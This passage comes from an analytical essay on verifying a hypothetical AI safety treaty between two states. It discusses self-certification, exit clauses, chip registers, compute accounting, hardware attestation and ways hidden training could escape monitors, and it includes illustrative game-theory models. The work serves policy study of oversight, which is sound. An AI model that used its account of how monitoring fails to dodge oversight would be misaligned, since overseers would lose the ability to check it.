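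The signature also leaves a record, which makes a violation more embarrassing if it is exposed, though no more likely to be exposed. Suppose a former employee publishes training logs in 2029 showing a violation in 2027. If A had signed nothing since the treaty began, it could say that the developer had misled it or that the rule had been unclear. A signed certificate for 2027 would make either excuse harder to use, and a legislator in A could ask who signed it and on what evidence.

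A fixed date also makes it easier for B to ask questions. If B asked in June whether a particular laboratory had followed the rules, A might take the question as an accusation, or guess that B had intelligence about that laboratory. The same question would look routine if B asked it every January about every large developer. B could also notice a change in A's behaviour and ask about it, for example if A signed the same sentence for four years and then sent a late certificate with different wording.

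All of this depends on someone being able to hold the signer to account. Under the model agreement, an official who signs without asking questions loses nothing. The official may even prefer to sign in good conscience without asking, because finding a violation would mean having to report it or lie.

A and B could reduce this problem by changing what the official certifies. The official might have to state that they had questioned each developer on a named list, received written answers and kept them. The agreement could also require A to answer B's questions within a month. Neither change would give foreigners access to laboratories. It would still be up to A to punish a careless or dishonest signer, so B would have more reason to rely on the certificate if A's courts, press or legislature could act against A's officials. A government that faces no such scrutiny could sign the same certificate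 at little risk.

### Confidence-building and "AI safety in parallel"

Another argument for light terms is that rivals can benefit from sharing more information even when they won't limit what they build. War on the Rocks (2026) assessed the planned US-China dialogue and incident channel as confidence-building measures. It described AI arms control as unpromising for now because cheating would be hard to detect, states would be reluctant to disclose their capabilities, and great powers unsure of AI's military value would hesitate to accept limits.

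The Cold War precedents show what such measures can achieve. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and the United States used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973 to prevent miscalculation. The hotline eventually led to a 1987 agreement to create centres for reducing nuclear risk, and in 2013 the two countries extended the centres' work to cyber crises. However, War on the Rocks points out that voluntary measures are easy to abandon. In 2023 Russia stopped sharing the information about its forces that a European agreement called for. Negotiating such measures can also become an end in itself. Still, if a party departs from what the others have come to expect, this may provide early warning.

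In a Carnegie Endowment commentary, *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) proposes "AI safety in parallel". Each country would reduce the risks of its own systems for the sake of its own security, whatever the other did. The two would also share some ways of testing models for dangerous abilities, such as discovering new pathogens or evading human control. Sheehan would accept some risk of helping the other side. He thinks Americans should probably want even their adversaries to adopt a technique that makes a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable.

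Sheehan also wants each side to know roughly what the other is doing, because leaders with no information will assume that their rival has abandoned safety to win the race. Neither side has to trust the other for this to work. If Chinese officials said they took a risk "very seriously", American officials couldn't rely on the statement, but Sheehan thinks further discussion would often show whether the Chinese had thought seriously about it. An official who had only signed a form would struggle to explain how the tests worked.

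That is a good argument for holding a meeting when certificates arrive, but Sheehan doesn't propose certificates or exit clauses. He thinks that enforceable, mutually binding agreements are probably impossible at present, and he treats any binding agreement as a bonus. A and B have gone further than he recommends by making each other a binding promise about safeguards. They could keep the January exchange, add a technical meeting and drop the promise. They would then not need a withdrawal clause, because neither would have a binding commitment to withdraw from.

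Supporters of pairing self-certification with a withdrawal clause also want the promise, because they hope a weak agreement will grow into a stronger one. *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* describes this as common. The hotline's history is less encouraging. Over fifty years it led to more communication about more kinds of crisis, but limits on weapons required separate treaties.

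Rivals sometimes accept inspectors. In a random sample of treaties that Koremenos (2016) describes in *(Re)discovering the continent*, 63 per cent of the disarmament agreements gave an intergovernmental organization a formal role in monitoring. The sample can't include negotiations that failed because someone insisted on inspections, so it doesn't show that A and B would accept them. Finke argues that nuclear inspections were accepted under the Non-Proliferation Treaty because of a strong belief in the danger of nuclear war. If governments came to fear AI as much, they might accept inspectors from the start, and there would be much less reason to begin with certificates alone.

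## The view that declarations need outside checks

Most of the detailed drafts of an AI treaty assume there will be inspectors. Under these drafts, states would report on themselves mainly so that inspectors know where to go and can compare the reports with what they find. A's certificate states only a conclusion, so it gives an inspector little to work with. People who hold this view would have A and B exchange declarations but rely on them only as far as outsiders can test them.

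### What the drafts require

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) would require each state to report the amount and location of its large concentrations of advanced chips. The reports must allow others to verify the hardware at declared sites and to detect secret ones. The treaty leaves open who would do this, since states promise only to negotiate in good faith about admitting independent evaluators and setting up an international agency.

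*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the proposals published since 2023 and proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty that focuses on auditing developers. Once a model passed a compute threshold, government AI safety institutes would evaluate it during development, with access to its inner workings. If they found the risk unacceptable, the state would have to pause the project. Accredited private firms could audit the developer's security and management. The treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian models, with no security exemption.

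The most detailed text comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organization that expects superhuman AI built with present methods to cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop large-scale training. Within 120 days, each party would gather its large clusters of AI chips into declared facilities and submit a register of the chips' location, type, quantity and serial numbers. A cluster counts as large if it has more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each party would then update its register at least every 90 days, or about four times for each of A's certificates.

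| Draft | What parties report | Training thresholds (total calculations) | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute cap treaty (2023) | amount and location of large chip concentrations | regulation above 10²¹, ban above 10²⁴ | an agency still to be negotiated |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty (March 2025) | customers' use of computing power, through cloud providers | a number for the safety institutes to set | safety institutes and accredited auditors |
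| MIRI agreement (November 2025) | a chip register every 90 days, and each training run above 10²² before it starts | monitoring above 10²², ban above 10²⁴ | US and Chinese inspectors and a joint technical body |

According to MIRI's May 2026 *Summary* of the agreement, a state could withdraw on twelve months' notice, four times the notice A and B require of each other.

These drafts are far more ambitious than the model agreement. MIRI's would ban training on the scale that already produces leading models, and Scher and colleagues accept that governments lack the will to adopt it yet. But the drafts' methods could also be used to check a more modest promise. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research institute RAND, argue that much of the work is the same whatever the rule. A verifier has to establish which models,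 data and code a developer used, and can then run the relevant tests on them.

### Checking one declaration

Suppose A and B add a chip register to their agreement, and A lists eleven data centres. Inspectors from B visit them, count the chips, check the serial numbers and install cameras so that nobody can remove chips unnoticed. The inspectors still don't know whether A has a twelfth data centre, or how A has been using the chips they counted.

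B's chance of finding a twelfth site depends on how large the site is. Scher and colleagues think that a site with computing capacity equal to more than 100,000 H100s would be hard to hide because of its buildings and electricity demand, and that intelligence services could probably find one equal to about 10,000. They are unsure about a site equal to 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100.

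Under a strict limit, even a small hidden site matters. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need two years to reach the forbidden 10²⁴ operations. A thousand of them, if they worked just as efficiently together, would need about twelve days, so A could break the MIRI limit at a site that B might never find. If the limit were instead 10²⁶, the level at which President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report, the same thousand chips would need more than three years, and A would have to build a much more visible site. A higher limit therefore makes secret violations easier to catch, but it permits more capable models. It would also have to come down over time because, by an estimate Scher and colleagues cite, the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year.

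Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips to searching for secret buildings, partly because developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many sites. The supply chain is narrow enough to make this plausible. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors used in AI chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines needed to produce them. Inspectors at the factories could record each new chip, and B could then ask A to account for every one that A had bought. The inspectors would miss chips sold before recording began, as well as the output of China's growing domestic industry unless China let them into its factories.

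B also wants to know what the listed chips did. The operator of each data centre declares its workloads, for example a training run that occupied 4,000 chips for nine days. Scher and Thiergart describe a way to test such claims, which they call compute accounting. Inspectors choose some of the declared jobs and rerun parts of them to see whether the results match. They then subtract the chip-hours used by all the declared jobs from the chip-hours available. If too few are left for a forbidden training run, A has kept the rule at that site.

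A low limit leaves little room for error here too. A data centre with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a thirty-day month. On the MIRI draft's figures, a run of 10²⁴ operations takes about 280,000 chip-hours, so A could complete one using about 4 per cent of the month's total. To rule that out, the operator would have to account for more than 96 per cent of the chip-hours, including idle time.

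Finding a place to do the reruns is difficult because A won't let B's inspectors take its code home, and B can't rely on A's computers, which A could rig to return the expected answer. Scher and Thiergart propose using a data centre that both sides trust, but admit that this would be hard to arrange. Article VII of *If Anyone Builds It*, a related version of the MIRI text, assigns the reruns to a new international agency with its own facility.

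Electrical measurements can test whether chips were idle or running existing models (inference) rather than training new ones. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, attached a sensor to the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 chip. He recorded the current while the chip did permitted work and fitted a detector to flag anything that looked different. He then hid 188 short training sessions among ordinary inference. The detector caught all of them, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

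The method depends on good recordings of the permitted work. When Kimpson left idle time out of them, the alarm sounded almost continuously while the chip was idle, which an inspector would notice. But an operator who corrupted the recordings could hide training without setting off the alarm. The experiment used one chip and a very small model, whereas frontier training uses thousands of chips. Kimpson also did not test an operator who adapted to the detector. Earlier detectors had trouble with unfamiliar methods of hiding training. Kimpson reports that Rahman and Tajdari (2026) identified training with 98 per cent accuracy, but that their detection rate fell to 43 per cent against one such method.

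Inspectors could also check the network connections between chips, because with current methods chips exchange far more data in training than in inference. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into blocks of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each block and very slow ones between blocks. The slow connections could carry a chatbot's answers but not the traffic of a large training run. Inspectors could confirm this arrangement without reading any code, though the check would become less reliable if developers learned to train models over slow connections.

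Staff could provide evidence on every part of A's declaration, including whether the register omits a site. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and interviews relatively simple to set up, but are unsure how well they would work. That depends on how many people know about a violation, how loyal they are and how well they lie.

### What is ready and what is not

Baker and colleagues sort these methods into six layers. Three depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence agencies. B could get some assurance from these with relatively little preparation. The other three depend on equipment: security features built into chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could probably get round the equipment until researchers make substantial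 progress on a long list of problems.

They describe the layers as largely independent, which matters because weak checks can add up. If each of three unrelated checks had an even chance of catching a violation, A would escape all three only one time in eight. Whistleblower programmes and interviews are somewhat related, though, because a government that frightens its engineers weakens both.

Scher and Thiergart think that physical inspections could begin at once if governments allowed them. They estimate that engineers could design and test one type of secure processor for monitoring AI chips in less than two years, and then attach it to existing chips. Most of the other methods they examined need years of research. A year later, Scher and colleagues adopted an earlier estimate that it would take two to five years to develop monitoring features secure enough to deter a capable state. They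 knew of no significant progress since that estimate was published. Adding these features to existing chips might take another one or two years, while replacing the chips might take four. Remote monitoring that B could trust would therefore be three to nine years away. The parties would also have to build the trusted computing clusters, manufacture and install sensors, and possibly replace chips that they could not make secure.

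Scholefield and colleagues rank inspections as less feasible than satellite surveillance or the analysis of customs and financial records, which seems to conflict with Scher and Thiergart's claim that inspections could start immediately. Both can be right if the obstacle is political. Sending an inspector to count chips requires no new technology, but it requires the host's permission. Technical studies can easily leave out this political obstacle. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, assesses only technical feasibility and sets aside legal, commercial and sovereignty problems.

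Governments could test some verification methods before they have a treaty. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes trying them out in the enforcement of American export controls. For example, a chip's distance from a trusted server limits how quickly it can reply, so response times could help show whether an exported chip is still in the country that was supposed to receive it. The United States has its own reasons to want such checks, and the experience could later help with a treaty.

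### Why compute is easier to check than safety

All the checks on A's register concern chips and what they computed. A's certificate in the model agreement instead covers whether developers applied the agreed safeguards, and it is meant to assure B that A's frontier models are safe.

Researchers quoted by Scholefield and colleagues call computing power "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". Chips occupy buildings and use electricity, and two inspectors who count them should get the same number. Nuclear verification also relied on physical properties. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* notes that the Soviet Union had two missiles with an identical first stage, only one of which the INF Treaty banned. Telling them apart was an awkward measurement problem. Nobody has a comparable way to measure how an AI model will behave.

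The best available tool is an evaluation, in which testers give a model tasks to find out what it can do and how it responds. According to Scholefield and colleagues, small changes in the wording of the tasks can significantly alter the results, and testers can't foresee every situation in which a model might cause harm. They quote the UK's AI Security Institute, which runs such tests for the British government, as saying that evaluations cannot currently "act as a 'certification' function", a role close to the one A's certificate is supposed to play.

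The parties could also disagree about what a test result means. Scholefield and colleagues cite the researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test of some dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes isn't necessarily dangerous. For example, a model might answer questions about biology well but be unable to help a novice make a biological weapon. If one of A's models did well on a biology test, B might call it a violation, while A might say the model was just good at teaching biology.

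Even a reliable test would be of little use if A submitted one model and deployed another. Scher and Thiergart suggested testing models inside a secured part of a chip that would run only code both sides had approved and would confirm that the tested model matched the deployed one. They expected simple versions of this soon, but doubted that existing chips could resist attacks by a well-resourced state.

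A and B could respond by certifying something narrower. Baker and colleagues give the example of a rule requiring developers to put future frontier models through specified tests, and deal with any unmanageable risk, before deploying them widely. A could then certify that every model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations had undergone the tests, and attach the results. B could check the amount of computation, confirm which model A had tested and repeat some of the tests. B would then have much better reason to believe this certificate than the original. But Baker and colleagues warn that even perfect proof that a model stayed under a compute limit, or below a certain score, would not show that the limit or score was the right one. That judgement would still depend on the science of evaluation.

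### What inspectors learn besides compliance

Inspectors who can see enough to catch a state cheating may also see enough to harm it. Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, offer this as the main reason states so often pay for weapons when they could agree to do without them. They argue that monitoring has to make a state's arming transparent enough to assure others of its compliance, "but not so much as to threaten its security". If a rival needs to see more than the state can safely show, the two cannot agree, even though both would prefer restraint.

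A register of AI chips also shows other states what to target. Scher and colleagues count it as an advantage of their draft that other states could more easily watch chips in declared facilities and disable them if necessary. A general in A would see this as a reason to refuse. The draft also requires a developer to show the joint technical body all its code and data before any training run above 10²² operations. If A leads because of its training methods, the inspection would expose those methods.

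*Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021), a study of how new technology affects arms control, finds the trade-off in any agreement with monitoring but argues that its severity depends on the circumstances. War on the Rocks suggests that it could be severe for AI. Some nuclear agreements rested partly on both sides accepting that they were roughly equal and could destroy each other. A state that expects the winner of an AI race to gain a lasting monopoly may have no similar reason to hold back, and could find even a small leak of its methods intolerable.

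Rivals have still sometimes accepted intrusive checks. Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), tries to explain why some arms agreements include such checks while others rely on minimal transparency. According to New Books Network, she finds that uncertainty from domestic political change, such as a new leader or social unrest, can make agreement possible. If so, A and B might refuse inspectors for years and then admit them after a change of government.

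Coe and Vaynman's argument helps the case for starting with certificates alone, because it explains why two states might honestly want an agreement and still refuse inspectors, but it doesn't make the certificates more informative.

### Checks that reveal less

Supporters of outside checks reply that inspectors don't need to see everything. Much recent technical work is on reducing what one party must learn about another to catch a violation.

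One method uses hashes, which are short codes computed from files. The same file always gives the same code, but nobody can practically recover the file from the code. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes hashing all the data that enters or leaves an AI cluster, so that a verifier could later compare the hashes with the workloads the operator had declared. B would hold evidence about A's activity without holding A's data. The proposal doesn't deal with hidden data centres, so B would still need satellites, chip records or informants to find them.

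The MIRI draft's access rules are meant to limit exposure. Inspectors may not remove storage devices or data from a training facility, and sensitive sites could have more automated monitoring and fewer foreign visitors. A's armed forces would probably insist on this treatment for their own data centres, which are also where B would most suspect a secret project. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that unequal treatment could damage the agreement if parties thought it unfair.

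Hardware attestation is another possible check. A chip, or a secure processor attached to it, automatically records how the chip is used and signs the record with a secret digital key. Engineers have proposed one such design, called FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantee). *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists what the design could confirm, including how much computation took place, which training data the developer used (identified by hashes) and that certain operations did not occur. Scher and Thiergart think a chip might report only its general location, which could also make the register less useful as a list of targets.

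This would give B a report that A's officials had not written, but B would then have to trust the chip. Anyone who extracted the secret key could forge the reports. The manufacturer might also have built in a back door. Most AI chips are American designs, so China would have to trust that Nvidia had not done this, and the United States would need the same confidence in Chinese chips. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of this approach. *OVIG* (2026), which proposes a different way to verify training, cites attacks on secure hardware and calls attestation "important but incomplete". Chips without the feature would produce no reports, so B would still need to know how many A had.

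In principle, a zero-knowledge proof would avoid most of these difficulties. It would let A prove mathematically to B that a statement was true, such as that a training run stayed below the limit, without revealing anything else. However, *OVIG* describes current proof systems as costly and hard to use at scale for training large models. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports an alternative from the researcher Yonadav Shavit, in which both sides would run the checks on a neutral cluster that they jointly trust. This would require the kind of facility that Scher and Thiergart thought would be hard to arrange.

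MIRI does not expect governments to accept all this at once. It suggests starting with a joint commitment not to use AI for purposes such as cyber attacks on critical infrastructure, along with limited information sharing. The United States and China would then periodically disclose details of their most important AI systems and tell each other about major training runs in advance. They would wait until after these steps to negotiate limits that each could verify.

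States A and B could prepare for inspections before either was ready to allow them. Each January, A could give B hashes of its developers' training records along with its certificate. B could not read the records from the hashes, but if its inspectors gained access to the records years later, they could check whether A had altered them. The hashes would not reveal a training run that A had left out of the records from the start. To discover that, B would have to account for how A's chips had been used during that time.

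## How a certificate and an exit right affect each other

The January certificate and the right to leave are separate clauses in the model agreement, but each affects how much credibility the other adds. A simple model illustrates this. Its numbers are invented and are not estimates of how any government would behave.

### One certificate

B wants to know whether A complied last year. Before the certificate arrives, B puts the chance at p. Assume that a state that complied always signs, and that a violator signs anyway with probability s. When a signed certificate arrives, B's belief that A complied should become

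p / (p + (1 − p)s)

The numerator is the probability that A complied and signed, and the denominator is the probability that A signed, whether or not it complied.

Suppose B's initial belief, p, is 0.6. If every violator signs, s is 1 and B's belief stays at 0.60, which is the cheap talk critics describe. If only one violator in four would sign, B's belief rises to 0.86.

B therefore needs to know what would stop a violator from signing. If signing carries no penalty or expense and every state wants B's trust, nothing would stop it, and *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025), a game-theory paper, proves that extra rounds of such messages don't help. But a penalty or expense, however small, makes the messages somewhat informative if it falls more heavily on one kind of sender than on another. A fee for filing the certificate would achieve nothing, since honest and dishonest states would both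 pay it, whereas a risk of prosecution would fall mainly on officials who signed falsely.

### Five years of certificates

Now suppose that every violator signs, but that each false certificate comes to light with probability d a year. If five Januaries pass without an exposure, B has some reason to trust A more. After n such years its belief should be

p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − d)ⁿ)

where (1 − d)ⁿ is the chance that a violator escapes exposure n times in a row.

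| Yearly chance of exposure (d) | B's belief at the start | B's belief after five years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.98 |

Repeated certificates give B more confidence only because a false one could have been exposed and no exposure has occurred. If false certificates never come to light, a hundred certificates give B no more confidence than one.

Nobody knows d for AI. *How to Catch a GPU* traces 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced to the companies that own them. Investigators could probably trace much of the rest, which would leave around a million unaccounted for and put a rough limit on the size of any hidden cluster. But the chance of finding such a cluster depends on what intelligence agencies can do when they combine their methods, which public information doesn't reliably show. *Additional research for Plan A*, by the forecasting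 group AI Futures Project, calls the group's modelling of covert AI projects a "current best guess" and lists the subject for further work.

This uncertainty makes a clean record less reassuring, because each year without an exposure is evidence that B can't see what A is doing as well as evidence that A is honest. Suppose B thinks its methods are equally likely to catch half of all violators each year or none of them, which averages 25 per cent. If B knew that d was 0.25, its belief that A is honest would reach 0.86 after five years. Because B's methods may not work at all, it should reach only 0.74.

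### Adding a way out

With the exit clause, A has three choices:

- It can comply, which is worth K.
- It can cheat and sign anyway. This brings a gain G, but with probability d B finds out and A loses L, so on average it is worth G − dL.
- It can leave openly, which is worth E.

If G is 10, L is 50 and d is 0.1, cheating is worth 10 − (0.1 × 50) = 5. A state that doesn't want to comply will leave if leaving is worth 6, but stay and lie if leaving is worth only 2.

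The good exit therefore removes the liar, but it also raises the standard that compliance has to meet. With the poor exit, A complies if K is at least 5. With the good one, K has to be at least 6. Three versions of A, which value compliance differently, would behave as follows:

| Value of compliance (K) | If leaving is worth 2 | If leaving is worth 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | signs and cheats | leaves |
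| 5.5 | complies | leaves |
| 7 | complies | complies |

Suppose B thinks the three kinds of state are equally likely. With the poor exit, all of them sign, and a certificate has a two-in-three chance of being true. With the good exit, only the last one signs, so every certificate is true, but the chance that A is complying falls from two in three to one in three. Easy exit therefore makes the certificates more truthful but the agreement less durable. B is better off only if it gains more from the liar leaving than it loses from the state in the middle row leaving.

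Changing the notice period is one way to adjust E. If A had to give twelve months' notice instead of three, B could use the extra time to prepare, and leaving might be worth 4 to A instead of 6. A state that wanted out would then do better by cheating, which is worth 5. The agreement would keep more members, but more of them would be submitting false certificates.

A higher chance of exposure avoids this trade-off. If d rises from 0.1 to 0.2, cheating is worth nothing on average, and even the poor exit is better than lying. A then complies as long as K is at least 2, which is true for all three versions of A. B would gain more from doubling its chance of catching A than from any change to the withdrawal clause.

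### What sets the values

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) discusses two factors that affect the stability of an AI agreement. The first is how much a state improves its chance of winning the race by defecting first. The agreement is more stable when that improvement is small. The second is how much the agreement lowers the probability of a catastrophe, because a state that abandons it gives up that protection. In the model, a smaller head start lowers both G and E, and a larger cut in risk raises K.

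These values can change while the text of the agreement stays the same. In Plan A, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, the United States and China pause frontier development for several years. The researcher Tom Davidson objects that such a pause builds up "dry tinder", meaning computing power that developers could quickly redirect to research if the rules broke down. A and B restrict less than Plan A would, but their chips would also accumulate, so leaving might be worth 2 in the first year and 6 in the fifth.

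*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a version of this problem in which a leader and a follower agree to pause, but either may secretly resume. Cooperation is worth 2.5 to each and an open race 1.0, while a secret advance is worth 3.2 if the other side does not find out in time. The follower starts six months behind and would need twelve months to catch up with a leader that had stopped. To deter the follower from cheating, the leader needs about a 32 per cent chance of finding out within those twelve months. At that level, the expected value of cheating is 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, the same as cooperating.

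Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so the longer the follower waits, the faster it could catch up. After two years it would need only 5.74 months. Monitoring at the original intensity would then have about a 17 per cent chance of detecting cheating in time. The leader would see a longer record of good behaviour just as cheating became more attractive to the follower.

More monitoring can make up for the lost time, but it costs more, and eventually the countries would rather race than pay for it. In Gan's main example, this happens after about 19 months. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last almost 32 months, and if monitoring cost twice as much, the agreement could not begin. Gan chose these payoffs and costs for illustration, so the dates aren't forecasts. The direction of the result is more robust because it follows from chips accumulating while the visible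 gap between the countries stays the same.

### Trust in both directions

K has been fixed so far, but the value of compliance to A depends on whether A thinks B is complying. Suppose compliance is worth 8 to A if B also complies and nothing if B is secretly cheating. A then needs to be at least 62.5 per cent confident that B is complying for compliance to beat cheating, and 75 per cent confident for it to beat the good exit, which is worth 6. Five years without an exposure at d = 0.1 would bring A's confidence to 72 per cent. That is enough for A to stay and comply if leaving is worth 2, but slightly too little if leaving is worth 6.

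An easy exit also gives A a reason to be more confident that B is complying. If B would leave whenever it stopped wanting to comply, then a B that has stayed is probably complying. The same exit clause can therefore support an agreement between two governments that each understand that the other would leave rather than cheat, and undo one between governments that don't.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence is a "trust dilemma", in which each state prefers restraint as long as it trusts the other to show restraint too. A state then never needs to be certain of the other's restraint, so verification doesn't have to be perfect. Gan assumes a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country would do better by advancing whatever the other did, so only the fear of being caught holds it back. If *The Manhattan Trap* is right, modest evidence from certificates might be enough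 to keep two states in an agreement. Under Gan's assumptions, that evidence would not be enough unless the certificates helped someone catch cheating.

### States that do not know whether they comply

In the model, violators always know that they are violating the agreement. But A might sign a false certificate in good faith because its developers had misjudged or failed to report what their own systems could do. Suppose half of all violators are in this position. Even if all the others refused to sign, a certificate would raise B's belief that A is complying only from 0.60 to 0.75.

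The exit clause doesn't solve this problem, because a state that thinks it is complying has no reason to leave. An internal inquiry might help, but if it finds a violation, A has to decide whether to report it. If A keeps quiet, it faces a one-in-ten chance of losing 50, an expected loss of 5. It will report the violation only if it expects to lose less by doing so.

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) analyses this approach in domestic regulation. The authorities save money because they don't have to detect people who report themselves, and those people face a certain penalty instead of an uncertain one. A and B have no authority over them, so B would have to promise a milder response in advance and keep that promise when A reported itself.

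B would also have to make sure that A couldn't benefit from cheating and then confessing. If B's response to a confession reduced A's payoff by only 3, A could cheat on purpose, gain 10, confess and keep 7. The milder response makes sense only if A must also give up what it gained, for example by deleting the model.

### False alarms

The model also treats exposure as proof of a violation. Gan's published game leaves out false accusations, which could happen in practice. Suppose that each year B has a 0.05 probability of accusing a compliant state and a 0.1 probability of accusing a violator. An accusation in the first year should then lower B's belief in A's compliance from 0.60 to about 0.43, so B would still think it quite likely that A was innocent. Five years without an accusation would raise B's belief to 0.66, compared with 0.72 in the original model.

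False alarms do more damage when punishments are heavy. A loss of 50 was enough to deter cheating, but a compliant state now has a one-in-twenty chance of suffering it each year, an expected loss of 2.5. If leaving is worth 6, A will stay only if compliance is worth at least 8.5 before subtracting that loss. All three versions of A in the earlier table would leave.

In the "Yellow Rain" affair, the Reagan administration accused Moscow and forces allied with it of chemical and biological attacks in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. It failed to win support for the charge, and many US allies concluded that they could not trust American evidence (Roberts 2001, *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*). Roberts adds that such disputes became harder as treaties moved from nuclear tests, which either happened or did not, to biological research, where the line between permitted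 and forbidden work is unclear and some of the work takes place in private facilities. An AI safeguards rule would also have to deal with an unclear line and work done in private facilities.

### Intentions that change within the year

The growth in B's confidence over five years assumes that A stays the same kind of state throughout. Suppose instead that a compliant state has a 10 per cent chance each year of becoming a violator, and that a violator never becomes compliant again. With d at 0.1, B's belief that A is compliant would fall from 0.60 to 0.46 over five years without an exposure. Each such year raises B's belief slightly, but the chance that A became a violator that year lowers it by more.

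The yearly timetable makes this worse. A could sign truthfully in January, start cheating in February and not have to sign a false certificate for eleven months. In Gan's example, a follower that began cheating one year into the pause would need only about eight and a half months to catch up, so it could finish before the next certificate was due.

Changing circumstances also shorten an agreement that has a permanent exit. Suppose the state that values compliance at 5.5 usually values leaving at 2, but each year there is a one-in-five chance that it values leaving at 6. It will leave the first time that happens, so its chance of still being a member after five years is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent, even though it wants to comply most of the time.

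A temporary escape clause of the kind Rosendorff and Milner model for trade could let A suspend its obligations that year and remain a member. In their model, such a clause can sustain an agreement even between governments that care little about the future, as long as the penalty for using it is low enough. A government that openly bears the penalty also shows that it intends to return to compliance. The institution has to confirm that the government did so and inform the other members, which is much easier than forcing it to comply.

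If A could suspend the safeguards and pay for it, its January certificate could truthfully state that it had complied with them from January to May and suspended them from June to December. B would learn more than it would from a false certificate, and A would still be a member.

An exit right might make A more candid even if A never uses it. *Strategic information transmission with sender's approval* (2020) models a sender who gives information to a receiver, who then makes an offer. The sender can refuse the offer by leaving, which would make the receiver much worse off. The paper identifies conditions under which the sender can credibly reveal some of what it knows without the sender leaving. For instance, A might admit in January that one of the safeguards had become unbearable, hoping that B would change it. But this requires B to have something to offer, and the model agreement has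 no procedure for changing its terms.

### Exposure that nobody punishes

Much of the model depends on L, the loss that A suffers if B catches it. Iklé (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, argued that the risk of detection will not deter a state unless it expects the consequences to outweigh its gains. He distinguished between responses that restore the situation that would have existed without an agreement and those that go further.

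If B responds to a violation only by restoring the old situation, A has no reason to use the exit clause. Suppose leaving is worth 6 to A, and B responds to a violation as it would to withdrawal, by ending its own restraint. A then gets 6 if it is caught cheating, the same as if it had left openly, and 10 if it is not caught. Iklé, in a passage Roberts quotes, summed up the cheat's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". If d, the chance of detection, is 0.1, cheating is worth 9.6 on average. Raising d lowers that average, but it stays above 6 unless detection is certain.

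The easy exit therefore makes certificates more truthful only if a state caught lying ends up worse off than one that leaves. With G at 10, E at 6 and d at 0.1, the loss from exposure must be more than 40, so the model's figure of 50 is enough. But if B punished only half the violations it found, the expected loss from exposure would fall to 25 and A would go back to lying.

B may have good reasons not to punish. Iklé thought that an injured state would have to make a "double sacrifice", paying more for its own defence and risking a more intense arms race. He also expected that it might not want to endanger other policies that seemed more promising, and that sanctions would affect cautious violators more than adventurous ones. In Gan's game, B responds to a violation by resuming its own development, but only if the position it recovers is worth the added cost and danger, as it is with Gan's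 main set of numbers. If a race carried an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe, B, the leader, would prefer to keep waiting even after catching the follower in a violation. No amount of monitoring would then deter the follower until about six months of safety research had made a race less dangerous.

More members would not necessarily make punishment more likely. Roberts observes that Middle Eastern members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty took little interest in bringing North Korea back into compliance, and that East Asian states cared little about Iraq, because neither group felt threatened by the other region's violator. In an agreement between only A and B, the injured state would at least care about the violation, but it would have to respond alone.

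## Whether false declarations come to light

Nobody knows how likely a false AI certificate would be to be discovered, but governments have filed arms-control declarations for decades, and some governments have lied in them. Three agreements are worth comparing because they differ greatly in how much outsiders can check the declarations.

| Agreement | What members report | How often | Who checks |
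|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention (in force 1975) | relevant facilities and activities | yearly, under an arrangement of 1986 | no inspectors |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (in force 1997) | any chemical weapons, then relevant chemicals and facilities | on joining, then yearly | an international inspectorate |
| New START (2011 to 2026) | long-range nuclear weapons | twice a year, with notices of changes in between | American and Russian inspectors, up to 18 visits a year by each side |

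### Yearly returns without inspectors

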